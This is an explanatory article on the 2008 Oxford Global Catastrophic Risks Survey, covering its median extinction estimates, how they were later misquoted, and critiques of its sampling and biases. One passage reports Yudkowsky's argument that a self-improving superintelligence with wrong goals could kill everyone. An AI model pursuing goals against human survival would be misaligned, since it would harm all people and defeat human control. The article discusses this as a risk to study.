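# The 2008 Global Catastrophic Risks Survey and its 19% estimate of human extinction by 2100

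## The Oxford conference, the questionnaire and the answers

The 2008 Global Catastrophic Risks Survey was an informal questionnaire about disasters that might happen before 2100. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, researchers at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), gave it to people attending a conference in Oxford on 17–20 July 2008 and published the answers in a five-page report, *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008). The two figures that became widely known were a 19% chance of human extinction before 2100 and a 5% chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone by then. Both are medians of the participants' best guesses, not outputs of a model.

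A median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, so half lie at or above it and half at or below. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 19%, 30% and 90%, the median is 19%, and it would still be 19% if the last person had answered 31%. A median therefore doesn't show how far apart the answers were.

The survey's 19% estimate is for human extinction alone, meaning the death of every human being, which was the most severe outcome in the questionnaire. Much of the writing around the survey concerns broader categories. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an essay collection launched on the first evening of the conference, use "global catastrophic risk" loosely for a risk that could seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. An influenza pandemic that kills 10 million people qualifies, even if some region escapes it, but an earthquake that kills 10,000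 does not, and they leave the definition vague between those two points. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a worldwide tyranny that never ends. Global catastrophes are a familiar part of history, and Bostrom and Cirkovic list the Black Death, the Spanish flu and both world wars as examples. Bostrom said when he opened the conference that no existential catastrophe had happened yet, as the journalist Ronald Bailey recorded in Reason's *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?*

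### The conference

Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 to study what it called big-picture questions for human civilization. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history he wrote when the institute closed, Sandberg (2024) recalls only three salaried researchers besides the director in the early years. He counts the 2008 conference as a milestone in building an academic community around global catastrophic risks, and notes that AI was then one topic among several. FHI began to make AI a primary subject around 2011. Oxford's philosophy faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024, according to its closing statement.

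Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Cirkovic organised the conference partly to bring together contributors to their new book, according to *Some Pics from the Catastrophic Risk Conference at Oxford* (2008) from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank with which both men had ties. Delegates were to get an overview of the main risks and of the methods that scholars in different disciplines use to study them, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Conference* (2008) page.

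The programme had 21 lectures, and astronomy was the most common subject, with four. David Morrison reported that a telescope survey had catalogued more than 80% of the most dangerous near-Earth asteroids. William Napier and Arnon Dar covered comets, supernovae and gamma-ray bursts, and the fourth lecture was about the death of the universe over trillions of years or more. Two lectures dealt with disease. John Oxford spoke on the influenza of 1918, and Ali Nouri spoke on biotechnology, which had already allowed scientists to rebuild the 1918 virus from scratch. Two more dealt with nuclear weapons. Joseph Cirincione described how a regional war with as few as 100 warheads might chill the planet and destroy harvests, and William Potter and Gary Ackerman discussed terrorists who steal a bomb or build one. Peter Taylor explained how insurers model catastrophes and why their techniques fall short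 for new threats such as biotechnology. Dave Frame reviewed the idea that climate change could threaten humanity's existence and placed it well outside established scientific knowledge. The Global Catastrophic Risks Conference's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008) also include talks on particle physics, social collapse, ecological diversity and the psychology of doomsday belief.

Molecular nanotechnology and artificial intelligence each had one dedicated lecture, both on the last morning. These two subjects received the highest extinction estimates in the survey.

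### What the questionnaire asked

Sandberg and Bostrom listed eight risks and asked respondents how likely each was to kill at least one million people, at least one billion people, or everyone before 2100. They also asked for the risk of extinction from any cause. Respondents could add other risks and say what they would recommend to policymakers.

The eight entries do not all count deaths in the same way. For wars, nuclear wars and nuclear terrorism, the question covered the total killed in all such events up to 2100, so many small conflicts could together pass a million deaths. For pandemics and nanotechnology accidents, it covered only the single biggest event. The lowest threshold, a million deaths, is also modest by the standard of the conference's own book, in which Bostrom and Cirkovic left it vague whether a toll of that size counts as a global catastrophe.

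The list omits climate change and astronomical hazards, although the conference programme gave astronomical hazards a lot of time. Three of the eight entries describe technologies that did not exist in 2008. The easiest way to learn what those entries meant then is from the speakers' talks, which Bailey summarised in Reason's *The End of Humanity* (FHI paid his travel costs).

Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, took "molecular nanotechnology" to mean machines that build products atom by atom, not the fine powders and coatings already called nanotechnology. They imagined desktop "nanofactories" that would turn simple raw materials into nearly anything, including water filters, solar cells, houses, and weapons far more powerful than existing ones. Striking first with such weapons would be an advantage. Individuals as well as states could own them, and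 Phoenix thought that destroying things looked much easier than defending them. Phoenix and Treder expected all this within a couple of decades.

"Superintelligent AI" meant a hypothetical machine whose abilities far exceed those of any human. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argued that such a machine could think a million times faster than a person, completing a year's thought in 31 seconds. If it had access to its own source code, it could improve itself repeatedly, using each improvement to make the next. He called this process an intelligence explosion. He argued that humans would get one attempt to give the machine goals compatible with their survival. He thought existing computers were probably powerful enough to run an AI, but researchers did not know how to write one.

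### The medians

Sandberg and Bostrom published these medians for the period up to 2100, along with a warning to take them with a grain of salt:

| Risk | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI (total killed) | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars (total killed) | 98% | 30% | 4% |
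| Single biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars (total killed) | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Single biggest nanotech accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Single biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism (total killed) | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Overall risk of extinction | not asked | not asked | 19% |

The ranking of the risks changes almost completely between the first column and the last. War and natural pandemics rank highest in the first column, where AI is seventh of eight. In the last column, AI and nanotech weapons tie for first, and natural pandemics fall to seventh. Which risk is "the biggest" in the survey therefore depends on the number of deaths being considered.

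The change depends on how steeply each row falls. The median for a natural pandemic is 60% for a million deaths, 5% for a billion and 0.05% for extinction, so the chance of extinction is a hundredth of the chance of a billion deaths. The same ratio is 3% for nuclear terrorism, 10% for nuclear war, about 13% for all wars, 20% for an engineered pandemic and 50% for both nanotechnology rows. The AI row does not fall between a billion deaths and extinction. Its medians were 10% for a million deaths and 5% for each of the other two outcomes. A ratio of medians is not any particular person's opinion, and respondents may have rounded to convenient numbers, but the pattern fits a belief that diseases leave survivors and that a hostile superintelligence would not. Yudkowsky had described AI in those terms, saying that "Failure kills you immediately" and that there would be no final battle and nowhere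 to hide.

The median estimate for extinction by nanotech weapons is 5%, but for extinction by all wars it is only 4%, which seems inconsistent. If weapons kill people only in wars, a consistent respondent can't rate extinction by nanotech weapons as more likely than extinction by all wars. If every respondent had been consistent and answered both questions, the median for nanotech weapons couldn't have been higher either. Some respondents may have thought that nanotech weapons could kill everyone without a war, which is reasonable if a lone individual with a nanofactory could do it. Alternatively, the two medians may come from different groups of people, because Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers and some respondents may have answered only one of the questions. The published figures are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

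According to Bailey, the speakers on nuclear war and nuclear terrorism acknowledged that neither could cause extinction. The survey's median estimate of the chance of extinction was close to that view for nuclear terrorism, at 0.03%, but was 1% for nuclear war. Ackerman also cited an expert who saw a 50% chance of a nuclear terrorist attack within ten years. The survey's 15% for the rest of the century looks low by comparison, but it refers to attacks that kill at least a million people in total, and a crude bomb might kill far fewer.

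The overall figure of 19% came from a separate question and covers extinction from any cause, listed or not. Spread evenly over the 91 and a half years from the conference to 2100, it would be about 0.23% a year, but participants probably did not picture an even spread. Sandberg (2008) described the leading extinction threats as improbable for the moment but likely to grow in *Yaaay! We're doomed!*, a blog post published four days after the conference. He named bioweapons, nanoweapons, superintelligence and "other bangs", meaning extinction events nobody had yet thought of.

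### Risks and policies that respondents added

In answer to the open question, several respondents named a totalitarian world government, disasters caused by climate change, ecological or resource crises, and "other risks", some specified and some unknowable. Further suggestions were asteroid and comet impacts, poor crisis management, attacks on societies that depend on fragile computer systems, electromagnetic pulses, genocide, contamination carried back by space probes, physics experiments and a decline in quality assurance. Sandberg and Bostrom give no probabilities for any of these. Respondents suggested physics experiments even though Sandberg wrote in his blog post that nobody at the conference took physics disasters seriously.

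Of the additions, world government fits the survey's design least well, because the questionnaire measures severity only in deaths. A permanent global dictatorship, which Treder had warned the conference about, could be an existential catastrophe but might kill relatively few people.

On policy, several respondents wanted nuclear disarmament, or at least arsenals too small to cause an existential catastrophe. They also wanted weapons that are harder to launch by accident and smaller stocks of highly enriched uranium, which Potter had identified as the hardest thing for a terrorist bomb-maker to obtain. Sandberg and Bostrom's summary of the advice begins with these proposals, even though the median estimate for extinction by nuclear war was only 1%. Perhaps respondents had the 10% chance of a billion deaths in mind, or perhaps disarmament was the only remedy with a detailed programme. Cirincione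 had told them that both leading candidates for the American presidency endorsed it.

For biotechnology, the ideas included global rules with enforcement, defences against misuse, and an international body that would study catastrophic risk as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change studies the climate. Respondents disagreed about nanotechnology, AI and human cognitive enhancement. Some would have avoided funding them, while others wanted crash programmes so that the technologies would end up in the right hands and could be used against other dangers. Other proposals included research on computer security and preparing for whole categories of disaster instead of individual types. A few concerned survival after a disaster, including refuges. The economist Robin Hanson had proposed these in his lecture as places from which a few survivors could rebuild society.

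These answers are separate from the recommendations of a policy workshop that the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) helped run in Oxford on 21 July, the day after the conference. FHI's *Reports* page lists the workshop's conclusions as the institute's second report.

### Missing information

Sandberg and Bostrom do not state how many people received the questionnaire, how many answered it, or what fields the respondents worked in. "Participants" could include both the speakers, most of whom specialized in a single risk, and anyone who came to listen. Bailey described the audience on the first evening as small, but that does not indicate how many people filled in the questionnaire over the following days.

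The day of the survey is also uncertain, because the Future of Humanity Institute's website gives its timing only as "during the conference". Participants could have answered on the Friday, before the lectures on AI and molecular manufacturing, or on the Sunday afternoon, just after them.

Apart from a one-sentence description of the task, readers have only the table's labels to show how the questions were worded, and the labels don't define a nanotech accident or superintelligent AI. If an army used an AI to run a war, one respondent might have entered the deaths under AI and another under war. Bostrom and Cirkovic had themselves made a similar complaint about a 2007 survey by the World Economic Forum. They objected that several of its risks were so poorly defined that the reported opinions were hard to interpret, and they called clear definitions "an essential first step" for anyone who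 wants to assign probabilities.

The closest thing to raw data is the report's appendix, where Sandberg and Bostrom plot each answer as a grey dot and mark the median with a bar. They shifted the dots slightly so that identical answers would not hide one another. They left out blank answers, so the number of dots can differ between questions and may be lower than the number of people who took part.

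## How the figures have been cited and misread

Sandberg and Bostrom warned under their table of medians that some of the blank answers might have meant zero, and that cognitive biases had probably affected the results. Later writers repeated the 19% in philosophy papers, magazine articles and forum posts, often without either warning. Some also misread it as a sum, an average, or the probability of something other than extinction.

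### Citations since 2008

The survey reached a wider audience seven weeks after the conference, when the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published *How can we reduce the risk of human extinction?* (Sandberg, Matheny and Ćirković, 2008). The essay argued that anyone who values future generations should give priority to preventing extinction, and it cited the survey as evidence that new technologies were the main worry. The version that IEET reprinted gave none of the survey's percentages and reported only that fears about the misuse of new technologies had dominated the answers. "Misuse" fits nanotech weapons and engineered pandemics, but it fits AI less well. Yudkowsky had warned the conference about a machine with the wrong goals, which could kill everyone without anybody misusing it.

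Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, kept more of the caveats. He wrote that people who had examined the question typically put total existential risk this century at 10–20%, and that such estimates rely heavily on subjective judgment. In a footnote, he described the survey as an informal poll of "mainly academic experts", identified the 19% as a median, and warned that the respondents might not represent the wider expert community. The footnote's only other estimate is an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, from the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change. Over a century that comes to 9.5%, so the footnote's two estimates roughly match the ends of Bostrom's range, although both are for extinction and the range is for existential risk.

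Stern assumed a 0.1% yearly chance of human extinction in order to choose a discount rate, and did not mean the figure as an estimate. A discount rate sets how much less a future benefit counts than a present one. Stern thought it wrong to count people's welfare for less merely because they live later, but he allowed for the chance that there would be no later people.

Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016) presented this assumption as an estimate in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*. In a full-page quotation, they wrote that if it was correct, a typical person was over five times likelier to die in an extinction event than in a car crash. The Atlantic built an article on the comparison. After a critic on Tumblr pointed out the mistake, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues published an erratum and the magazine corrected its text. The magazine's correction mistakenly gave the annual chance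 as .01 instead of .001, according to *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016), an essay on risk communication. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also cited the Oxford survey, but said only that a reasonable estimate was hard to make, according to *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*, a 2018 post on a forum for effective altruists.

Journalists were less cautious with the 19%. In Vice's *The Looming Extinction of Humankind, Explained*, Phil Torres and Peter Boghossian attributed it to "a 2008 survey of experts" and used it to argue that Stern's 9.5% was quite low. They admitted that such estimates could be wrong but didn't mention that the survey was an informal questionnaire at a conference.

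*Why haven’t we found aliens yet?* (Boeree 2018), an article for Vox, doesn't mention the survey. It says that specialists in existential risk put the chance of complete human extinction this century at between 5 and 19 percent, and calls that unacceptably large. The 2018 forum post recognised the 19% but reported no source for the 5%. The 5% might be the survey's median for AI, in which case the range would run from the risk of one cause to the risk of all causes, but that is a guess. The post's author had nevertheless adopted "~10% or 5-19%" as an answer to give in conversation.

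In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad accurately cites the survey's median estimate of a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100 as an example of "existential risk pessimism", the view that the risk this century is very high. Many pessimists conclude that reducing the risk has astronomical value, but Thorstad argues that pessimism weakens that conclusion.

The argument starts from a simple model in which each century of human existence is worth *v* and extinction has the same probability *r* in every century. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is *v/r*. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of survival by *f* × *r*, so the gain is *f* × *r* × *v/r* = *fv*. This doesn't depend on *r*, so halving a 20% risk is worth no more than halving a 2% risk. If the value of each century instead grows steadily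 (*v*, 2*v*, 3*v* and so on), the gain is *fv/r*. A person who puts the risk at 20% should then value the same proportional cut one hundredth as much as a person who puts it at 0.2%. Thorstad thinks the best way out for pessimists is to claim that the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level, but doubts that claim. The argument requires only that some people believe numbers as high as 19%, whether or not they are correct.

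Participants in the 2018 forum discussion also disagreed about how much the total matters. Gregory Lewis, who worked at FHI, suggested that it might matter surprisingly little for decisions, and that comparisons between risks, such as AI and nuclear war, matter more. Another participant replied that at the high end of the range, preventing extinction would be a cheap way to save people who are already alive, so the case for it would depend less on concern for future generations.

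Wikipedia's *Global catastrophic risk* article kept the survey's "informal" label but described the respondents as experts. Academic writing on extinction still cited the 19% estimate in 2025, describing it as similar to the one in six chance of existential catastrophe that the philosopher Toby Ord gave in his 2020 book *The Precipice*.

Some people have confused the survey with other publications. In a Boing Boing forum thread, *Humanity isn't likely to extinguish itself, writes SETI scientist*, a commenter credited the 19% to Bostrom and Cirkovic's book, which was published before the survey had any results. An online bibliography gives the 2008 survey's abstract in its entry for *Global catastrophic risks 2016*.

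### Adding up the risks

The 19% is the median answer to a separate question about extinction from any cause, not a total of the other rows. The 2018 forum post suggests a total when it describes the survey as covering various risks and adds, "Taken together, they give a 19% chance by 2100."

The eight extinction medians actually add up to 17.58%. Adding is the right method for one person who assigns every possible extinction to a single cause, since humanity can go extinct only once. Someone who judged each risk in isolation, as if the others did not exist, would need a different method. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them happens is 1 minus the chance that none does:

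1 − (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.9995 × 0.9997) ≈ 16.4%

This calculation counts nuclear war twice, because "all wars" already includes it. Without the separate entry for nuclear war, the result is about 15.6%. Nanotech weapons might also kill people in wars, so even 15.6% may include some double counting.

There is a deeper problem with all three totals, which is that medians do not add. Suppose that three people estimate the chance of extinction from AI and from nanotechnology, and that each person's total is the sum of the two:

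| | AI | Nanotechnology | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Second person | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Third person | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 20% |

The two medians add up to 10%, but the median total is 20%. Two of the three people are each very worried about a different technology, so neither column's median reflects their worry. The sum of the medians can also be higher than the median total. If the three pairs of answers were 0% and 5%, 5% and 0%, and 5% and 5%, the medians would again add up to 10%, but the median total would be 5%.

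The gap between 17.58% and 19% therefore doesn't measure how much risk respondents assigned to asteroids, climate change or unknown threats. For the same reason, the medians can't show what share of the 19% comes from new technologies, although some writers have said that most of it does. Sandberg and Bostrom did not publish means, which would not have this problem because the mean of the totals equals the sum of the means when the same people answer every question.

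### Extinction restated as existential risk

Thorstad's paper gives the 19% as a chance of human extinction, but in *High Risk, Low Reward*, a blog post summarising the paper, he writes that the conference's attendees "put existential risk by 2100 at nearly one in five". The change doesn't affect the mathematics, because his simple model assumes that every existential catastrophe is an extinction. But it changes what the respondents are reported to have said, because existential risk also includes outcomes such as a permanent worldwide tyranny, which would not count as extinction.

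Existential catastrophe is a wider category than extinction, so a consistent person can't consider it less likely. The respondents who named totalitarian world government as a further risk might have given a noticeably higher figure for existential catastrophe. As a measure of respondents' views on existential risk, the 19% is therefore more likely to be too low than too high. However, Bostrom defines existential risk in terms of "Earth-originating intelligent life", not human beings, so human extinction could fall outside his definition of existential catastrophe if machines replaced humanity and went on to have a good future.

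The same distinction matters when the survey's 19% is compared with Ord's one in six, or about 17%. The two figures are close, but Ord's covers the next hundred years instead of the period to 2100, and it includes catastrophes that leave survivors who can never recover, as 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* points out. Thorstad cites both figures alongside the astronomer Martin Rees's estimate of a 50% chance that civilisation collapses by 2100. A collapse need not be permanent, so the three figures are estimates of three different outcomes.

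### The median as a mean, and the missing date

In one online discussion, a commenter wrote that the survey's respondents gave humanity a mean 79% chance of surviving the century. The published figure is a median, and it corresponds to an 81% chance of survival.

A few very high answers can make a mean much higher than the median. For example, Aird's (2020) public database of existential risk estimates includes figures from the forecasting site Metaculus, where in July 2019 users' median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 1% but their mean was 8%. The mean of the Oxford answers could likewise be well above the 19% median, or below it.

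Aird also reports a mistake about dates in an appendix of published risk estimates compiled by Simon Beard, a researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, and his co-authors. According to Aird, the appendix says that the survey gave no time frame for its predictions about individual risks. Aird thought this was incorrect but was not certain. It is incorrect, because Sandberg and Bostrom say they asked about disasters of different types "before 2100". The mistake is understandable, since only the row for overall extinction risk in their table has a date in its label.

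Aird's database also converts the survey's 19% over 92 years into 20.47% over a full century. The conversion assumes a constant yearly risk, although Sandberg expected the leading threats to grow. The two decimal places also suggest more precision than an informal poll can provide.

### The 5% for superintelligent AI

The survey's 5% for AI is the estimated chance that superintelligence kills everyone before 2100. It is easy to misread as the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone if somebody built it. The estimate also depends on whether anybody builds one by 2100, and Sandberg and Bostrom did not ask how likely that was.

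For any one person, the two probabilities are related as follows:

chance of extinction by AI before 2100 = chance that superintelligence is built by then × chance that it kills everyone by then, if built

A respondent who answered 5% and thought there was a 50% chance that somebody would build superintelligence by 2100 must have put the chance of extinction if it were built at 10%, because half of 10% is 5%. If they thought the chance of its being built was 25%, the same answer would imply 20%. If they were sure it would be built, their estimates of the chance of extinction overall and the chance if it were built would both be 5%. This calculation applies to one person's estimates. Dividing the survey's median by a guess about the typical respondent's timeline would not give the median of the respondents' conditional estimates, for much the same reason that medians do not add.

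The difference matters to anyone who uses the figure after learning more about AI. If the first respondent in the example became certain that superintelligence would arrive before 2100, and changed no other belief, their estimate would have to rise from 5% to 10%.

80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, does the reverse calculation with a 2017 survey of AI researchers. The researchers gave a 75% chance that high-level machine intelligence would be developed by the end of the century, and a 5% chance that, if developed, it would have an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction. 80,000 Hours multiplies the two to get about a 4% chance of a major AI disaster. The 2017 survey's 5% differs from the Oxford survey's 5% because it is conditional on the technology being developed, has no deadline for the harm, and includes outcomes other than extinction. Aird's database lists it directly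 below the Oxford figure, so a reader could easily think the two groups agreed.

### Why the number spread

People cited the survey partly because there was little else to cite. A 2018 forum post conceded that the best support available for a 10% estimate was an informal survey from a conference ten years earlier, and asked whether there were better sources. Lewis, who worked at the institute that had produced the survey, replied that he knew of none the post had missed.

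Other reasons are a matter of interpretation. The survey was early, and its results were FHI's first research report. The report is a few pages long and covers eight risks in one table, so a writer on AI, pandemics or nuclear war could quickly find a relevant number. Oxford's name probably made an informal poll seem more authoritative, and a group's median may have looked more reliable than one author's guess. In Aird's spreadsheet, the survey has a "subjective quality weighting" of 10, compared with 3 for the Metaculus forecast and 1 each for Ord's and Rees's estimates.

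In the same forum discussion, Beard argued that the caveats were lost because people handle very uncertain numbers badly, especially in public debate. Even when an author gives a range, he said, commentators soon drop it and keep a single figure. He gave the example of the Stern assumption, which people went on using "as if it was something quite different".

Repetition can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Aird warns that the estimates in the database are unlikely to be independent, because many of the people who made them had probably talked to each other or seen each other's figures. When a later author's estimate is close to 19%, that may be partly because the 2008 survey influenced it.

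## Criticisms of the sample and of the way the questions were asked

Critics of the 19% estimate have doubted that people at a conference on catastrophe think like other informed people, and that an informal questionnaire could capture even the attendees' own views. Sandberg and Bostrom shared some of these doubts.

### Who came to the conference

By August 2010, a user called XiXiDu had started a thread titled *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and the future of AI. The thread asked for the evidence behind the warnings of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), where Yudkowsky worked. When a commenter brought up the Oxford survey, another objected that its respondents had all thought these risks important enough to attend a conference about them, so their views were probably extreme.

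This is an argument about selection bias, which arises when the people who answer a survey differ systematically from the group it is meant to represent. The effect can be large. Suppose 1,000 scholars could have gone to Oxford, and 800 of them put the chance of extinction at 2% while the other 200 put it at 20%. Their median estimate is 2%. If 1% of the optimists and 10% of the pessimists attend, the audience has 8 people who say 2% and 20 who say 20%, so its median is 20%.

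One commenter in the thread replied that most of the attendees were not AI specialists but worked on asteroids, nuclear weapons, biological weapons, astrophysics or cost-benefit analysis, yet the median estimate for extinction by AI was 5%, more than a quarter of the overall median of 19%. The reply has some merit, although that ratio isn't AI's share of the total risk, because medians don't add. At least half of the people who answered the AI question must have given 5% or more, so a few enthusiasts couldn't have produced that median alone unless many of the other participants left the question blank.

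The reply is weaker as a defence of the 19% estimate. An astronomer with no special interest in AI may still be more pessimistic than most astronomers, and may have attended the conference for that reason.

Another commenter suggested that the conference attendees gave high estimates because they knew the most about the risks. On this view, people who have never studied a risk dismiss it without thinking, and their estimates rise as they learn more. If so, the attendees' answers would be better than other people's, and a survey of the general public would give misleading estimates.

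Both explanations predict high answers from the people who attended, so the survey can't distinguish between them. To do that, Sandberg and Bostrom would have needed answers from equally well-informed people who stayed away, or from the same people before and after they studied the subject. They had neither. They also did not report the number of respondents or their fields, so nobody can compare the astronomers' answers with those of the AI researchers.

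Cremer and Kemp (2024) make a broader version of the objection, about the whole field, in *Democratising Risk*. They argue that the study of existential risk grew out of an unusual set of values, including the belief that humanity should use technology to transcend its biology, and that most of the field works in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area. Their complaint is mainly about which outcomes researchers count as catastrophes and which policies they recommend. It applies less directly to a question about the death of every human being, which can be defined without a theory of value. But shared values could affect which dangers people take seriously, and the conference's programme, which included lectures on nanofactories and self-improving AI, reflected its organisers' interests.

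### What the speakers told them

The talks may have influenced the answers. According to Bailey's report for Reason, the nuclear speakers had conceded that their subjects did not threaten extinction, whereas the speakers on AI and nanotechnology had presented theirs as extinction threats. The median extinction estimates were likewise higher for AI and nanotech weapons than for either nuclear risk.

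*Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks* (Tickell, 2008), which covers the policy workshop held the next day, supports Bailey's account of at least one speaker. It reports that Potter considered it implausible that terrorists could threaten humanity with extinction by nuclear means in the near term.

A talk can change opinions a little. *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes an online experiment in which readers rated their concern about AI risk from 1 to 10. The average rating was 0.5 points higher after they had read essays on the subject. However, the experiment measured concern rather than estimates of probability, and it did not establish whether the readers had learned something true or had only been swayed by persuasive writing.

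The lectures on AI and molecular manufacturing may have influenced the answers to the Oxford survey, but nobody knows whether participants filled in their forms before or after hearing them. The speakers and the respondents may also have agreed because they found the same arguments convincing. Organisers can remove this doubt by collecting the forms before the discussions start, as at least one other conference on risk did.

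### Unpacking and availability

Sandberg and Bostrom named two biases that had probably affected the results. One was unpacking bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more probable when its possible causes are listed separately. In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published an experiment in which Stanford students estimated the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a particular cause. The average estimate for "natural causes" was 58%. When the students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the averages were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the single estimate was 32% and the separate estimates added up to 53%.

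The Oxford questionnaire asked separately about eight kinds of disaster. This probably raised the estimates for those risks, and the overall estimate too if respondents had them in mind when they made it.

A list of specific risks can also lower an overall estimate, because people tend to forget what is not on it. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed this in 1978 with a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. People who saw the full diagram attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems". The researchers then showed different people a version with several branches removed. This group should have attributed about 47% of failures to "all other problems", which now included the missing causes, but they attributed only 14%. The Oxford list left out climate change and astronomical hazards, so respondents may have allowed too little for them in their overall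 estimate. Because the list could have biased that estimate in either direction, unpacking bias is not a reason to assume that the true median belief was below 19%.

The availability heuristic is the habit of judging something more common or more probable because examples come easily to mind. In 1973 Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 of the 152 people thought most were more common in first place. Words that begin with K are easier to think of than words with K in third place.

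Yudkowsky (2006) had drafted a chapter on such errors, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, for the book that the conference launched. Human extinction is a difficult case for the availability heuristic because nobody can remember an example. People may rely instead on films, novels or a lecture from that morning, which would lead them to overrate dangers that make a good story and underrate Sandberg's "other bangs", the extinction events that nobody has thought of yet.

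### Blank answers and very small numbers

Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, which could have raised the medians a great deal if some respondents meant zero when they left a question blank. Suppose five people answer 1%, 3%, 5%, 10% and 20%, and four others leave the question blank. The published median would be 5%. If the four blanks meant zero, the answers would be 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 3, 5, 10 and 20, and the median would be 1%.

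Counting blanks as zeros can never raise a median, and it would be wrong for anyone who left a blank because they had no opinion. A virologist might skip a question about nanotechnology because she knows nothing about it, while an engineer might skip it because he is sure that nanofactories are impossible. The problem is probably worse for speculative technologies than for wars, which everyone knows something about, so it could have affected the ranking of the risks as well as their estimated size.

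Participants who did write a number often had to choose a very small one. The median for extinction by a natural pandemic, 0.05%, is one chance in 2,000, and the median for nuclear terrorism, 0.03%, is three in 10,000. Few people are practised at telling such small chances apart. 1% and 0.01% look close together on a percentage scale, although the first is a hundred times the second. A respondent who thinks in whole percentages and wants to say "very unlikely, but not impossible" will write 1%, even if one in a million is closer to what they believe.

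This kind of rounding matters most in the extinction column, where nearly all the quoted figures come from. It matters much less for the 98% chance that wars kill a million people.

### Answers given in company

A group's median can be more accurate than a typical member's guess, but only under certain conditions. *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018) explains the reasoning with Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and they answer independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If the other 100 copy the first person, the majority will be right 60% of the time, the same as one person alone.

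Rowe and Beard note that surveys at conferences put the independence of the answers at risk, because participants may influence one another. Participants in Oxford evidently discussed probabilities, which the survey asked them to estimate. Sandberg recalled in *Yaaay! We're doomed!* that practically every disagreement at the conference had been about probability of some kind. Anonymous answers from home would only partly help, since people in a small field already know one another's views.

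The theorem also assumes that each person is more likely to be right than wrong. There is no track record to show whether anyone meets that condition when predicting extinction this century. If most of the group shares the same mistake, adding more people will not correct it and will only make the wrong answer look more certain.

### Beard, Rowe and Fox's review

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) give the most thorough assessment of the survey's method in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reissued in an open-access collection in 2024. Its appendix gave the survey no time frame. They reviewed 67 published claims, five of them from the Oxford survey, about 13 kinds of hazard. About 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on subjective opinion.

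They then rated each method on a four-point scale from "very low" to "high". Rigour means how well a method uses the limited evidence, accessibility means how easily a small research group can apply it, and utility means how much it helps with policy and communication. The Oxford survey is an example of a simple opinion survey, in which researchers collect answers and take the median or mean:

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
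|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Simple opinion survey | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured elicitation, such as Delphi | High to medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

These ratings are informal judgments, and they have changed. In their 2018 working paper, Rowe and Beard rated simple surveys "high" for how easily people can communicate and use the results, which is part of what the later study calls utility. The ratings also describe the method in general, and Beard and colleagues say that surveys vary greatly in quality. They say many are designed with little concern for the diversity of participants or for measuring uncertainty. They call a 2018 survey of AI researchers an honourable exception, but do not say the same of the Oxford survey.

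They also criticise researchers who keep quoting weak estimates when better ones exist. The working paper gives the example of a 2015 report for the Global Challenges Foundation, which used the Oxford survey as its only source for the probability of unknown future risks, even though Sandberg and Bostrom had published no such probability.

#### Delphi and IDEA

Beard and colleagues recommend wider use of structured expert elicitation, which follows a set procedure for choosing experts, questioning them and combining their answers. The best-known version is the Delphi technique, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s:

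1. A facilitator sends the same questions to a panel of experts, who answer separately and give their reasons.
2. The facilitator returns a summary of the answers and reasons without names, and asks anyone with an extreme answer to justify it.
3. The experts revise their estimates in the light of the summary.
4. The facilitator repeats the process for one or more further rounds, in the hope that the answers converge.

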